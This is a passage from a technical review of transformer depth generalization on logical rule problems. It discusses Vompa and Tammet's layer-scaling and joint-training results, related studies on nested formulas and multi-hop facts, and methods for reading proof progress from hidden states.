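Vompa and Tammet tested how layers and conditions interact by training models with two, four and eight layers on RP problems up to depth 6. Neither depth in the table is therefore unseen, though both may be out of reach for the smaller models. The models also trained on written proofs and r2 pairs but answered directly in this test. The figures are accuracies (%) at a width of 256, averaged over three runs:

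| Proof depth | Layers | RP, one condition per rule | RP, two conditions | RP, three conditions | LP, one to three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| 5 | 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| 5 | 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 69 |
| 6 | 2 | 85 | 68 | 59 | 53 |
| 6 | 4 | 92 | 77 | 60 | 57 |
| 6 | 8 | 95 | 93 | 81 | 62 |

The four-layer models do well on proofs that chain five or six rules when each rule has a single condition, even though four layers are too few to apply that many rules one at a time. Their accuracy falls steeply as the number of conditions rises, while the eight-layer models' accuracy drops much less. Vompa and Tammet take this as a sign that models with enough layers use forward chaining, while shallower ones have to rely on rule composition.

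The eight-layer results fit this account well. Going from four to eight layers raises accuracy at depth 5 by 6 points with one condition per rule, 17 with two and 25 with three, so the extra layers help most where merging rules would be hardest. The evidence that four-layer models merge rules is weaker. Two rounds of merging cover only four rules, yet two-layer models reach 84% on one-condition problems at depth 5, so they must get many of these answers from shortcuts or partial computations. Their accuracy also falls as conditions are added. The four-layer models could be using better versions of the same methods.

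A merged rule can have many conditions, so composition should benefit from attention heads that can handle more information. Vompa and Tammet kept four heads and increased the width from 128 to 512, and only the four-layer models improved significantly. At depth 5, their accuracy rose from 88% to 93% with one condition per rule, from 73% to 80% with two, and from 63% to 72% with three. This matches Vompa and Tammet's account, but the comparison has little power to detect gains in the eight-layer models, which had less room to improve on the easier problems. On three-condition problems at depth 5, the eight-layer average rose from 85% to 91%, but the runs varied too much for the difference to be significant.

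Direct answers matched written steps to within one percentage point at every depth up to 6 only with at least 16 layers on RP, 24 on LP* and 48 on LP. It remains unexplained why so many layers are needed, since about eight should be enough for depth 6 if each layer can perform a round of forward chaining. Vompa and Tammet consider whether composition could account for the extra computation, but see no reason why it would have to be spread over so many layers. Composition would also leave intermediate statements unproved, whereas they find more signs of proved intermediate statements in their probes as layers are added. They suggest that the models may mix the two methods.

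These models had attention layers but no feed-forward networks, which may also contribute to the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues' construction uses feed-forward networks to check that all of a rule's conditions hold. However, Vompa and Tammet found no systematic improvement when they added them to eight-layer models, so their absence probably explains only part of the discrepancy.

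## Adding layers while training only on shallow proofs

Eight layers may be too few for proofs of depth 9–12, so the poor scores of eight-layer models at those depths don't show how well a model with more layers could do. Vompa and Tammet therefore trained models with 8 to 128 layers on the same RP problems, with queries up to depth 6, and tested them on depths 7–12. On LP, the accuracy of direct answers at these unseen depths rose from 62.7% to 93.2%. In a smaller comparison with up to 32 layers, extra layers helped only models that had also learned to write out proofs.

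### Two-way attention and joint training

The models are small decoders with the design of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. The eight-layer version has about 2.2 million parameters, a width of 256, four attention heads per layer and no feed-forward networks. The models take symbols as input instead of English. Each symbol's input vector includes a label such as "fact", "condition" or "conclusion", so the models don't have to infer the symbol's role from the text.

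In an ordinary decoder, the order of the rules can hinder a proof. Suppose the theory about Ada lists wise → glad before quick ∧ calm → wise. The tokens of the first rule can't attend to the second, so their representations can't include the conclusion that Ada is wise, however many layers the model has. Only tokens that come after both rules can combine them. With two-way attention, every token in the problem statement can attend to every other, though the model still produces its output from left to right.

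The other change is to train one model on direct answers and written proofs together, which Vompa and Tammet call the corrective objective. Each training sequence contains a problem, its direct answer, and a proof by forward chaining. Both outputs can attend to the problem but not to each other, so neither can copy from the other. They share the model's parameters, so the layers that process the problem have to support both tasks. A direct answer gives the model one piece of feedback per problem, while a written proof gives feedback on every intermediate conclusion. Splitting the two outputs into separate training examples barely changed direct accuracy on LP at depths 0–6, which was 85.3%, compared with 85.7% for the combined format.

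The table shows how these changes affect the direct answers of eight-layer models (accuracy in %). The last row adds the r2 pairs, near-identical problems with opposite answers:

| Training | LP, depths 0–6 | LP, depths 7–12 | RP, depths 0–6 | RP, depths 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 56.8 | 48.2 | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| With two-way attention | 56.8 | 49.3 | 89.2 | 78.1 |
| With joint training | 66.3 | 48.5 | 92.6 | 76.2 |
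| With both | 81.0 | 55.4 | 98.4 | 73.6 |
| With both and r2 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 98.4 | 72.9 |

Two-way attention alone doesn't change accuracy on LP, but it adds almost 15 points at depths 0–6 when the model also learns from written proofs. Perhaps the model rarely learns to use the extra connections without feedback on intermediate steps. At depths 7–12 on RP, accuracy falls slightly as the other scores improve. With eight layers, then, the changes help with problems from a new sampler but not with deeper problems from the sampler used in training.

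The training horizon of 6 applies to the queries. The written proofs add one conclusion at a time, using the first rule that applies, so some may derive a statement deeper than 6 before reaching the query. Such statements are probably rare, but they make the test slightly less strict.

### From 8 to 128 layers

The larger models all used two-way attention, joint training and r2. They learned from the same problems as the eight-layer model, and their accuracy (%) on problems with up to 30 predicates was as follows:

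| Layers | Direct, LP, 0–6 | Direct, LP, 7–12 | Written steps, LP, 7–12 | Direct, LP*, 7–12 | Direct, RP, 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 87.1 | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 60.3 | 83.5 | 67.9 | 74.1 |
| 24 | 99.3 | 70.0 | 91.0 | 76.7 | 84.9 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 | 81.7 | 93.5 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 98.3 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 96.0 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
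| 128 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 98.5 |

With 24 layers, direct answers on LP are almost perfect up to depth 6, but accuracy at depths 7–12 rises by 23 points between 24 and 128 layers. Accuracy at the depths seen in training is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at greater depths. The 48-layer model gets 99.9% of LP problems right up to depth 6 and 76.2% at depths 7–12.

A lack of layers can't easily explain that gap. If each layer performed one round of forward chaining, 16 layers would be enough for depth 12, yet the 16-layer model scores 60.3% on the deeper LP problems. Training on queries up to depth 6 rewards a model for completing six rounds but doesn't require the later layers to continue the same way. It isn't clear why adding many more layers helps.

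The improvement is also uneven, with lower scores at 16 and 96 layers than at the sizes just below them. Vompa and Tammet give one result for each size, but results vary between runs. Three runs of the eight-layer model averaged 58.3% on LP at depths 7–12, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the two dips on LP could be chance. The 96-layer model does worse than the 64-layer one on all three samplers, both directly and with written steps, so its training run may have gone less well. The 15-point jump from 96 to 128 layers also rests on a single model, which took about two weeks to train.

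Adding attention heads didn't have the same effect as adding layers. In eight-layer models, going from one head to six raised direct accuracy on LP at depths 0–6 from 68.5% to 92.9%, and models with 8 to 16 heads scored about the same as the six-head model. At depths 7–12, every model with 2 to 16 heads scored between 59.5% and 63.0%. If each head keeps its width of 64, the 16-head model has roughly as many parameters as the 128-layer one, so parameter count alone can't explain the gains from adding layers.

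Longer training didn't substitute for more layers either. When the eight-layer model trained for 60 passes through the data instead of 15, its score rose two points to 64.6% on the deeper LP problems but fell almost five points to 68.3% on the deeper RP problems. Vompa and Tammet also tried reinforcement learning on models that wrote out their steps. One method, GRPO, brought no meaningful improvement on new problems, and another, FlowRL, made the models miss more valid conclusions as depth increased.

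### Direct answers against written steps

Vompa and Tammet conclude that adding layers closes the gap between direct answers and written steps within the training horizon, but that written steps remain necessary for deeper proofs. The 128-layer model's results (accuracy in %) mostly support this, with one exception:

| Test problems | Direct, 0–6 | Written steps, 0–6 | Direct, 7–12 | Written steps, 7–12 |
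|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, up to 30 predicates | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| LP*, up to 30 predicates | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 99.5 |
| RP, up to 30 predicates | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| LP, up to 60 predicates | 98.9 | 97.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| LP*, up to 60 predicates | 99.2 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| RP, up to 60 predicates | 99.5 | 97.0 | 88.9 | 81.0 |

On RP problems with up to 60 predicates, twice the training limit, answering directly is 8 points more accurate than writing out steps at unseen depths. Large RP theories can have many implications, so forward chaining may produce longer proofs than the model wrote in training. A model that answers directly doesn't have to write these proofs, though it still has to process the longer input.

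Vompa and Tammet count the gap as closed at a given number of layers only if direct answers are within one percentage point of written steps there and at every larger number tested. Within the horizon, the gap closes for every sampler and both problem sizes. With up to 60 predicates, this takes 8 layers on RP, 32 on LP and 64 on LP*. At unseen depths, the gap closes only on the larger RP problems, and only at 128 layers. This was the largest number tested, so it is unknown whether the gap stays closed in larger models. The accuracy of written steps on these problems had also fallen, from 86.2% with 48 layers to 81.0% with 128.

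Earlier results conflict on which kind of answer generalizes further. Sinha, Pal and colleagues observed that transformers not trained to generate proofs did better on problems with longer proofs. In ProofWriter, generating one step at a time worked far better at unseen depths than answering directly. Tong and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the family of problems. In Vompa and Tammet's comparison, the same model gives both kinds of answer, so differences in training or size can't explain the result.

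### Extra layers without written proofs

To test whether extra layers help without joint training, Vompa and Tammet trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers on direct answers alone. They kept two-way attention and r2. The table compares their direct accuracy (%) with that of the jointly trained models:

| Layers | Training | LP, 0–6 | LP, 7–12 | RP, 0–6 | RP, 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | direct only | 65.6 | 53.9 | 83.3 | 72.9 |
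| 8 | joint | 85.7 | 62.7 | 98.4 | 72.9 |
| 16 | direct only | 53.9 | 50.4 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| 16 | joint | 96.6 | 60.3 | 99.9 | 74.1 |
| 32 | direct only | 61.6 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| 32 | joint | 99.6 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 90.1 |

Without written proofs, the 16-layer model doesn't even learn the RP problems it trains on, and the 32-layer model does about as well as the eight-layer one. Models of both sizes are almost perfect on RP up to depth 6 when trained with written proofs. The extra layers are evidently useful, but the models didn't learn to use them from direct answers alone.

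The comparison is limited because r2 makes learning from direct answers harder. Larger direct-only models might therefore benefit from extra layers on ordinary RP data, though some of that benefit could come from shortcuts. The 16-layer model might also do better with different training settings, since these networks can be sensitive to them. When Vompa and Tammet turned off weight decay for the parameters that rescale hidden states, even jointly trained models scored around 50%.

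Joint training needs enough layers to be useful. On LP, it raised the direct accuracy of four-layer models by 15 points at depth 2, 9 at depth 3, 6 at depth 4 and about 3 at depths 5 and 6. Two-layer models gained at most 2 points.

Models can fail on deep proofs because they have too few layers or because training leaves layers unused. Shallow training problems can also cause failure, because they may not require a step that the model can keep repeating. This probably explains the 48-layer model's drop beyond depth 6. Vompa and Tammet kept the training horizon at 6 for every model size, so their results don't show how much training on deeper problems would have helped. In RuleTaker, which used 24 layers and only true-or-false labels, raising the training horizon from 2 to 3 was enough for nearly perfect answers at depth 5.

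### Nested formulas

Adding layers looks less promising in studies of nested formulas, where depth means the level of nesting. These studies are only a comparison for rule reasoning, because a formula shows which results each operation needs, so the model doesn't have to find relevant rules.

Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained small GPT-2 decoders to evaluate formulas that combine true and false values, formulas that combine truth tables, and arithmetic with three-digit numbers. The main experiments used 9,000 training examples per task, with nesting up to depth 5. On true-or-false formulas at depth 12, the model scored 51.8%, about chance. In arithmetic, where guessing almost never works, accuracy was close to zero by depth 8.

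Doubling the layers from four to eight changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point at any depth up to 10. Zhiyuan He argues that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting and that scaling up ordinary transformers may not solve the problem. But if the number of layers had been the main limit, the eight-layer models should have done better at depths 6 to 8. The result looks more like Vompa and Tammet's direct-only comparison, in which extra layers also helped little. The GPT-2 models had no feedback on intermediate results either, and far fewer examples than the 700,000 problems in the basic RP training set. The two studies therefore agree where their training is similar, and the formula results don't rule out gains from more layers with better training.

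Another experiment tried to separate the effect of nesting from that of length, meaning the number of operations. When training used formulas with at most five operations, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length. These averages understate the effect of length. At depth 4, accuracy was 100% with five operations, 86% with six and 70% with seven, after which it stopped falling steadily. Each correlation with depth is also based on only three or four depths.

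Zhiyuan He looked for a link between layers and nesting by applying the output layer of a six-layer model to its earlier hidden states. The correct answer tended to emerge at later layers for deeper formulas. But the example has only five formulas, and the model first reached a confident correct answer at the fifth layer for all those with depths 3, 4 and 5, so this is weak evidence that each layer handles one level of nesting.

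Breaking the task into steps helped more than adding layers. In Zhiyuan He's looped system, one network finds the parts of a formula that are ready to evaluate and another replaces them with their results. The system then repeats this on the shorter formula. It scored 66.7% on true-or-false formulas at depth 12, which is 15 points better than the direct model but still far from reliable. Repetition alone wasn't enough, since a version that looped without separating the two jobs fell to almost zero by depth 8.

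*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reaches a similar but slightly more hopeful conclusion about size. Large models trained from scratch on many formulas generalized a little beyond their training depth, but they did not find compact solutions that would work perfectly. General language models also struggled with deeply nested formulas, even with fine-tuning or written steps, because small errors carried through to the answer. Evaluating the formula piece by piece, following its structure, improved both kinds of model, but neither became perfect.

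Richard's *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures* gives a simpler example of a solution that training doesn't find. Richard derives parameters for a small decoder with one-dimensional token vectors that can complete sequences of nested parentheses at any depth. Decoders trained by gradient descent needed many examples and much larger vectors to be nearly perfect on tests close in depth to their training data, and did poorly when the gap was wider. Reusing layers may make such solutions easier to learn. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a recurrent-depth model trained on formulas nested up to depth 8 still scored above 90% at depth 14.

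### Chains of stored facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training data and how many layers a model needs to answer directly as chains get longer. Their task uses facts stored in the model's parameters instead of rules in the input. For example, a model might learn that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, learn who Robert's teacher is, and then have to name the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, which takes two lookups, or hops. The models were trained and tested on the same number of hops, so the study doesn't test generalization to unseen depths.

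Yao and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on all the individual facts and some of the possible questions. The larger of their two datasets has 500 people and 20 relations such as "teacher". There, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy on new questions. Three-hop questions needed ten times as many for 94.6%, and four-hop questions needed a hundred times as many for 100%. With half as much data, the three- and four-hop models got only about 5% and 6% right. (The exact thresholds lie somewhere between the amounts tested.)

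The number of possible combinations explains most of this growth. Each extra hop multiplies the possible sequences of relations by 20, so there are 400 sequences for two hops and 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. A longer chain therefore doesn't necessarily need more training examples if it has few variations. The exponential growth may not occur in rule problems, where the model reads the links in the input and doesn't need to memorize them.

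In a model that had learned four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues could decode the intermediate people in chain order from successively later layers. They also prove that this kind of layer-by-layer lookup needs more layers as the number of hops grows, and report that the required number grows linearly.

Training on shorter chains before longer ones substantially reduced the amount of data needed, while mixing the two from the start helped only modestly. Even when shorter chains came first, learning longer chains still took much more data.

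## Reading progress through a proof from the hidden states

Vompa and Tammet's 48-layer model is almost perfect on LP problems up to depth 6 but much less accurate on deeper ones, and we can't tell why from the scores alone. The model might prove six levels of conclusions and then stop, or it might not work level by level at all. Its hidden states can help distinguish these explanations. If a model builds a proof as its layers run, the states after layer 6 should contain more of the proof than the states after layer 3, and a suitable readout should detect the difference.

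### Three ways to read a hidden state

The usual tool is a linear probe. In the version that *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes, researchers freeze a trained transformer and record the hidden state h of one token after a given layer. They then train a small separate classifier to predict a label, such as "provable", from h alone:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the vector b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each layer has its own probe. If probes on the query's last token are 50% accurate after layer 2 and 95% accurate after layer 5, the answer becomes readable between those layers.

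A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can use anything that correlates with the label. Queries in ordinary RP problems are more often provable when there are many rules. A probe could therefore beat chance by reading the number of rules from a layer that has computed no part of the proof.

The logit lens needs no training, because it reuses the model's own output layer. Each layer l adds an update to the hidden state, so hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁), and the model normally computes its answer from the state after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier state:

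pₗ = softmax(U · Norm(hₗ))

Norm rescales the state, and U contains one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that decoding an intermediate state this way amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing.

That assumption can fail badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in the language model GPT-Neo, the logit lens favored some words over others until the very end of the network, and that it worked poorly on several other models. An early layer may contain the right information but store it in different directions from those the output layer uses. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a translation for each layer.

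Vompa and Tammet use a more restricted translation that can only rotate or reflect the space. They run the model on a sample of training problems and collect the hidden states after layer l as the rows of a matrix Hₗ. A second matrix, G, holds the states of the same tokens after the final layer. The Procrustes method then finds the matrix Rₗ that minimizes

‖HₗR − G‖, subject to RᵀR = I

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The condition RᵀR = I preserves all lengths and angles. To read a new state h, they rotate it to h̃ = hRₗ and compare it with the output vectors for the right and wrong answers:

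- z₁ = RMSNorm(h̃) · w(correct)
- z₂ = RMSNorm(h̃) · w(incorrect)
- P(correct) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

RMSNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The confidence is 50% if z₁ and z₂ are equal, 88% if z₁ is larger by 2, and 98% if z₁ is larger by 4.

The method never uses the labels to fit Rₗ, and it applies the same rotation to every problem, so the readout can't carry out the proof itself. A shortcut can still mislead it, because the final states in G already contain the model's answers. If an early layer encodes the number of rules, and that number correlates with provability, the best rotation may turn that encoding partly toward "provable". The r2 pairs, near-identical problems with opposite answers, reduce this risk by weakening such correlations.

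There is some evidence that rotation is the right kind of correction. From layer to layer, hidden states grow less similar to the role labels in the model's input vectors, such as "fact" or "conclusion". When Vompa and Tammet rotated the states back into the input space, they recovered much of the similarity.

### What each method predicts

A readout's score may rise at one layer and fall at the next. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a word that ranks highest at layer 10 before later layers overwrite it. The saturation layer is therefore the first layer from which the score stays within a stated margin of its final value. Suppose the confidence after layers 1 to 8 is 0.50, 0.58, 0.93, 0.71, 0.92, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.96. With a margin of 0.05, the saturation layer is 5 rather than 3, because the confidence falls outside the margin at layer 4.

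The way this layer changes with proof depth δ can help to distinguish between methods. Forward chaining needs δ rounds and rule composition about log₂ δ, while a shortcut such as counting rules takes the same number of layers at every depth. If each round takes one layer, the predictions are as follows:

| Method | δ = 2 | δ = 4 | δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | c + 2 | c + 4 | c + 8 |
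| Rule composition | c + 1 | c + 2 | c + 3 |
| Shortcut | c | c | c |

The constant c covers parsing the problem, producing the answer and, in rule composition, applying the fact at the end, and it can differ between methods. A model might also use several layers for each round, so the way the number of layers grows with depth is more informative than any single value. Each time the depth doubles, forward chaining adds twice as many layers as it did at the previous doubling, while rule composition adds the same number.

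*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a task that repeatedly updates a number. It treats a right value that appears gradually as consistent with step-by-step computation, and an unusually early answer as a sign of a shortcut. Rule composition also finishes early, so an early answer to a rule problem isn't enough to identify a shortcut, and the test is whether the saturation layer rises with proof depth.

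Provable and unprovable queries also need separate curves. A model could default to "unprovable" until it finds a proof. It would then seem to answer unprovable queries immediately, whatever their depth, and combining them with provable ones would hide how long the proofs take.

### The same model with one condition and with three

Vompa and Tammet ran the Procrustes readout on an eight-layer model with two-way attention, trained on r2 pairs and on both direct answers and written proofs. They read the query's token after every layer and plotted the confidence in the correct answer for each depth from 0 to 6, showing the median and the lower quartile, which three quarters of the problems exceed.

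The lower quartile converged from about layer log₂ δ (rounded up) when every rule had one condition, and from about layer δ when every rule had three. At depth 6, these are layers 3 and 6. Vompa and Tammet take the one-condition result as support for rule composition and the three-condition result as support for forward chaining. This agrees with the argument that merging rules becomes impractical when they have several conditions. The growth with depth is also evidence against a shortcut that uses the same few layers on every problem.

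The one-condition result has another possible explanation, though. A model could work from both ends of the chain at once. With the fact A and the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, one round proves B and also finds that D would be enough to prove E. The next round proves C and finds that C would be enough, so the two ends meet after two rounds instead of four. This takes about δ/2 rounds, which is hard to tell apart from log₂ δ at the depths in the test:

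| Proof depth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining, δ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Working from both ends, ⌈δ/2⌉ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Rule composition, ⌈log₂ δ⌉ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows are identical from depth 2 to depth 6 and first differ at depth 7, just beyond the training horizon of 6. Every problem in this experiment was within that horizon, so the curves show how the model solves problems at familiar depths but provide no direct evidence about unseen ones.

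The three-condition result may partly reflect difficulty. At depth 6, eight-layer models of this size get 19% of three-condition problems wrong, so the lower quartile falls among problems the model only just gets right, and its answers to these may settle late whatever method it uses. Vompa and Tammet also give no numerical margin for convergence. Measuring the saturation layer for each problem, with a fixed margin and several training runs, would give stronger evidence.

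If their interpretation is correct, the same parameters can carry out two algorithms, and the structure of the problem determines which one the model mainly uses. A model could also use both on the same problem, merging rules that have one condition and chaining forward through the rest. Gradient descent optimizes for correct answers, whether the model reaches them by one procedure or several. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), which studied path-finding in graphs, found that merging paths explained almost all of a model's answers but did not rule out that the model also used other methods or heuristics.

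The mean saturation layer can be misleading when a model solves different problems in different ways. If half the problems settle at layer 2 through a shortcut and the other half at layer 8 through forward chaining, the mean is 5, although no problem settles at that layer.

### Intermediate conclusions

The readout from the query's token shows when the answer appears, but not the proof behind it. To look for the proof, Vompa and Tammet applied the same readout to every token in the problem statement and compared the results with a logic solver's list of provable statements. In the theory about Ada, this would test whether the tokens for "quick", "calm" and "wise" also become marked as provable when the query is "glad".

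They measured the match by F1 on LP problems up to depth 6, using models of different sizes. The score rose with the number of layers, so provability was easier to read throughout the problem in larger models. Forward chaining would produce this pattern, since it proves each intermediate statement on the way to the query, but pure rule composition wouldn't, since it skips those statements. Training on direct answers shapes the output vectors for "provable" and "unprovable" only through the query's answer, yet these vectors can also be used to read the provability of other statements from the hidden states.

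But these models also learned to write out proofs, and the written proofs draw on the same representations of the problem. A token might record that Ada is wise because the model uses this to write the proof, even if the direct answer doesn't depend on it. Comparing these models with ones trained only on direct answers would help, although such models often fail to learn from r2 pairs at all. The rising F1 is good evidence that larger models compute more intermediate conclusions, but weaker evidence that they use them to answer directly.

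### Recovering proof trees from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for proofs in attention weights instead of hidden states. They tested LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on ProofWriter. They gave one version four worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuned the attention parameters of the other on the task.

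For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and combined them into one value per statement. They then split the recovery of a proof tree into two classifications. One identifies the statements that the proof uses, and the other assigns each of those a height in the tree. Both use a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar known cases and so has little capacity to learn the task itself. Each score compares the classifier's F1 with its F1 on attention from a randomly initialized model:

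score = (F1 − F1 random) / (1 − F1 random)

If the random model gives 0.6 and LLaMA gives 0.8, the score is 0.5, or 50%. The table shows the results for proofs with one rule application, as percentages:

| Statements in the problem | Accuracy, four examples | Useful statements, four examples | Useful statements, fine-tuned | Heights, four examples | Heights, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
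| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly, even with 24 statements, where the score for finding the useful ones was only 17.3%. It must have distinguished useful from useless statements somehow, so this summary of its attention misses much of what the model does. The height scores are far higher, but predicting height is easier. In a proof with one rule, the facts are at the bottom of the tree and the rule is presumably above them. Facts and rules also differ in wording, so the classifier may be detecting that difference.

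Hou and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only the layers up to a given point. In the version with worked examples, the score for useful statements levelled off by layer 2, while the height score rose until the middle layers. They conclude that LLaMA selects statements early and then works out the reasoning step. That ordering is plausible, but the results can't show how a model chains rules, because the analysis kept only ProofWriter problems with depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data.

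Hou and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems each. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the score for useful statements. They also tested robustness by negating one statement that the proof didn't need. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high. Both results suggest that the attention pattern contributes to the answer, but easier problems could also produce both clearer patterns and more reliable answers. They removed attention heads only in a test of a smaller model, GPT-2, on the unrelated task of finding the k-th smallest number in a list.

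*H-Probes* (2026) also looked for trees in hidden states, training linear readouts to recover a node's depth and the distance between nodes as language models wrote out a path. This setting differs from one in which models answer directly, without writing out steps.

### Why readable information may go unused

A probe shows that information is present, but later layers may not use it. Curth and colleagues found a case of this when they tested Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft language model, on stories about family relations. On stories with ten links, the logit lens found the right answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers, but only about 10% at the last layer. The final output was often a blank line instead of a relation, perhaps because the prompt didn't have the format the model expected. Something similar may happen in models that write out their steps. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes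 Weaknesses* (2026) found that some attention heads supported the correct next step while others suppressed it, and that removing the competing heads could restore the right answer.

Information may also become readable in a different order than the model computes it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in questions that chain stored facts, later links can become readable before earlier ones. For rule problems, a late saturation layer could mean the model finished the proof early but stored the result in a form the readout couldn't detect. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) likewise notes that a representation can affect behavior even when a given probe can't decode it.

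A more powerful probe won't necessarily show what a model uses. Vompa and Tammet cite work showing that a sufficiently flexible non-linear mapping can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and see whether the answer changes, as Yao and colleagues did to check their probes of stored facts.

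### Probes beyond the training range

Nobody seems to have published layer-by-layer readouts for rule problems deeper than those in training. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a sequence of reorderings of three or five objects. They predicted what share of the intermediate orders a probe should recover after each layer. In a sequence of T steps, the share after layer l should be l/T if the model applies one reordering per layer, and about 2ˡ/T if it merges neighboring reorderings. With T = 100, that is 6% against 64% after layer 6. The measured accuracy rose roughly exponentially, as expected if the model merges reorderings. Li and colleagues caution that a model using an algorithm must match the pattern predicted for it, but that a match does not prove the model uses that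 algorithm.

Merging is much easier here than in rule problems, because two reorderings always combine into one of the same size. But the models were nearly perfect only up to about the length of their training sequences, after which accuracy dropped steeply. The number of layers probably wasn't the limit, since most of the experiments used a 12-layer model, and 12 rounds of merging could in principle cover 4,096 steps. Longer sequences also put tokens in positions the model had never seen, which may have contributed. A curve that fits an efficient algorithm at familiar lengths doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will work at longer ones.

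Some models also combined a heuristic with merging. They first computed whether the final order required an even or odd number of swaps, which is easy, and then found the rest of the answer. These models tended to generalize worse than those that used only merging.

Curth and colleagues come closer to testing unseen depths. Each story describes a chain of family relations, and the model has to name the relation between the people at the two ends. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories with 2 to 10 links and tested them on stories with 11 to 15 links. They updated all the parameters in some models and used LoRA for others, which trains small additions to selected matrices, here only those in the attention modules.

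In the fully fine-tuned models, the correct answer appeared at later layers for longer stories, especially in larger models. The fully fine-tuned models did worse on stories longer than those in training. The LoRA models solved stories of all lengths at similar layers, and their accuracy didn't drop on the longer ones. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to spread the training lengths over all its layers has no layers left for longer stories.

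That would be a useful warning for rule reasoning, since the saturation layer could grow with depth even in a model that generalizes poorly. But a shortcut would also produce the flat curve of the LoRA models. The stories cover only three generations, so longer ones contain more brothers and sisters, and an extra sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged. Curth and colleagues acknowledge that longer stories may contain structural shortcuts. When they swapped hidden states between stories, they also found that the LoRA models did use more layers to combine information in longer chains, which the logit lens had not shown.

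*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trained a recurrent model on brackets nested up to depth 5, froze it, and then trained new probes on sequences nested up to depth 10. The probes identified unclosed brackets more reliably in this model than in the comparison networks. Since the probes learned from the deeper sequences, this shows that the information was present, but not that the model could use it.

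### How failure at unseen depths could appear

Suppose a model with a training horizon of 6 gets a provable query of depth 12 wrong. Three kinds of failure would leave different traces. The following are predictions, which no experiment on rule problems has yet tested:

| Failure | Readout of the query | Intermediate conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Early settling | moves to the wrong answer within a few layers and stays there | appear in no clear order, or not at all |
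| Stall at the training depth | stays at "unprovable" | appear in order up to about depth 6, then stop although layers remain |
| Running out of layers | hasn't reached "provable" by the last layer | keep appearing, at greater depths, up to the last layer |

If the hidden states settled on an answer early, that would suggest a shortcut. If progress through the proof stalled, the model would have learned to chain rules but not to continue past the depths seen in training. If the model ran out of layers, the same procedure would succeed in a network that could run it for longer.

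In an eight-layer model, it is hard to tell whether a proof stalls or runs out of layers. At one round per layer, a stall would end the proof at depth 6 and a lack of layers would end it at depth 8, but parsing could take up the two extra layers. The two cases should be easier to distinguish in the 48-layer model. If it stalls, conclusions of depth 6 might appear by layer 10 and nothing deeper in the next 38 layers. It might instead spread six rounds over all 48 layers, as Curth and colleagues suggest for their models. It would then run out of layers despite having far more than forward chaining needs, and a larger model trained on the same problems might spread the six rounds over even more layers.

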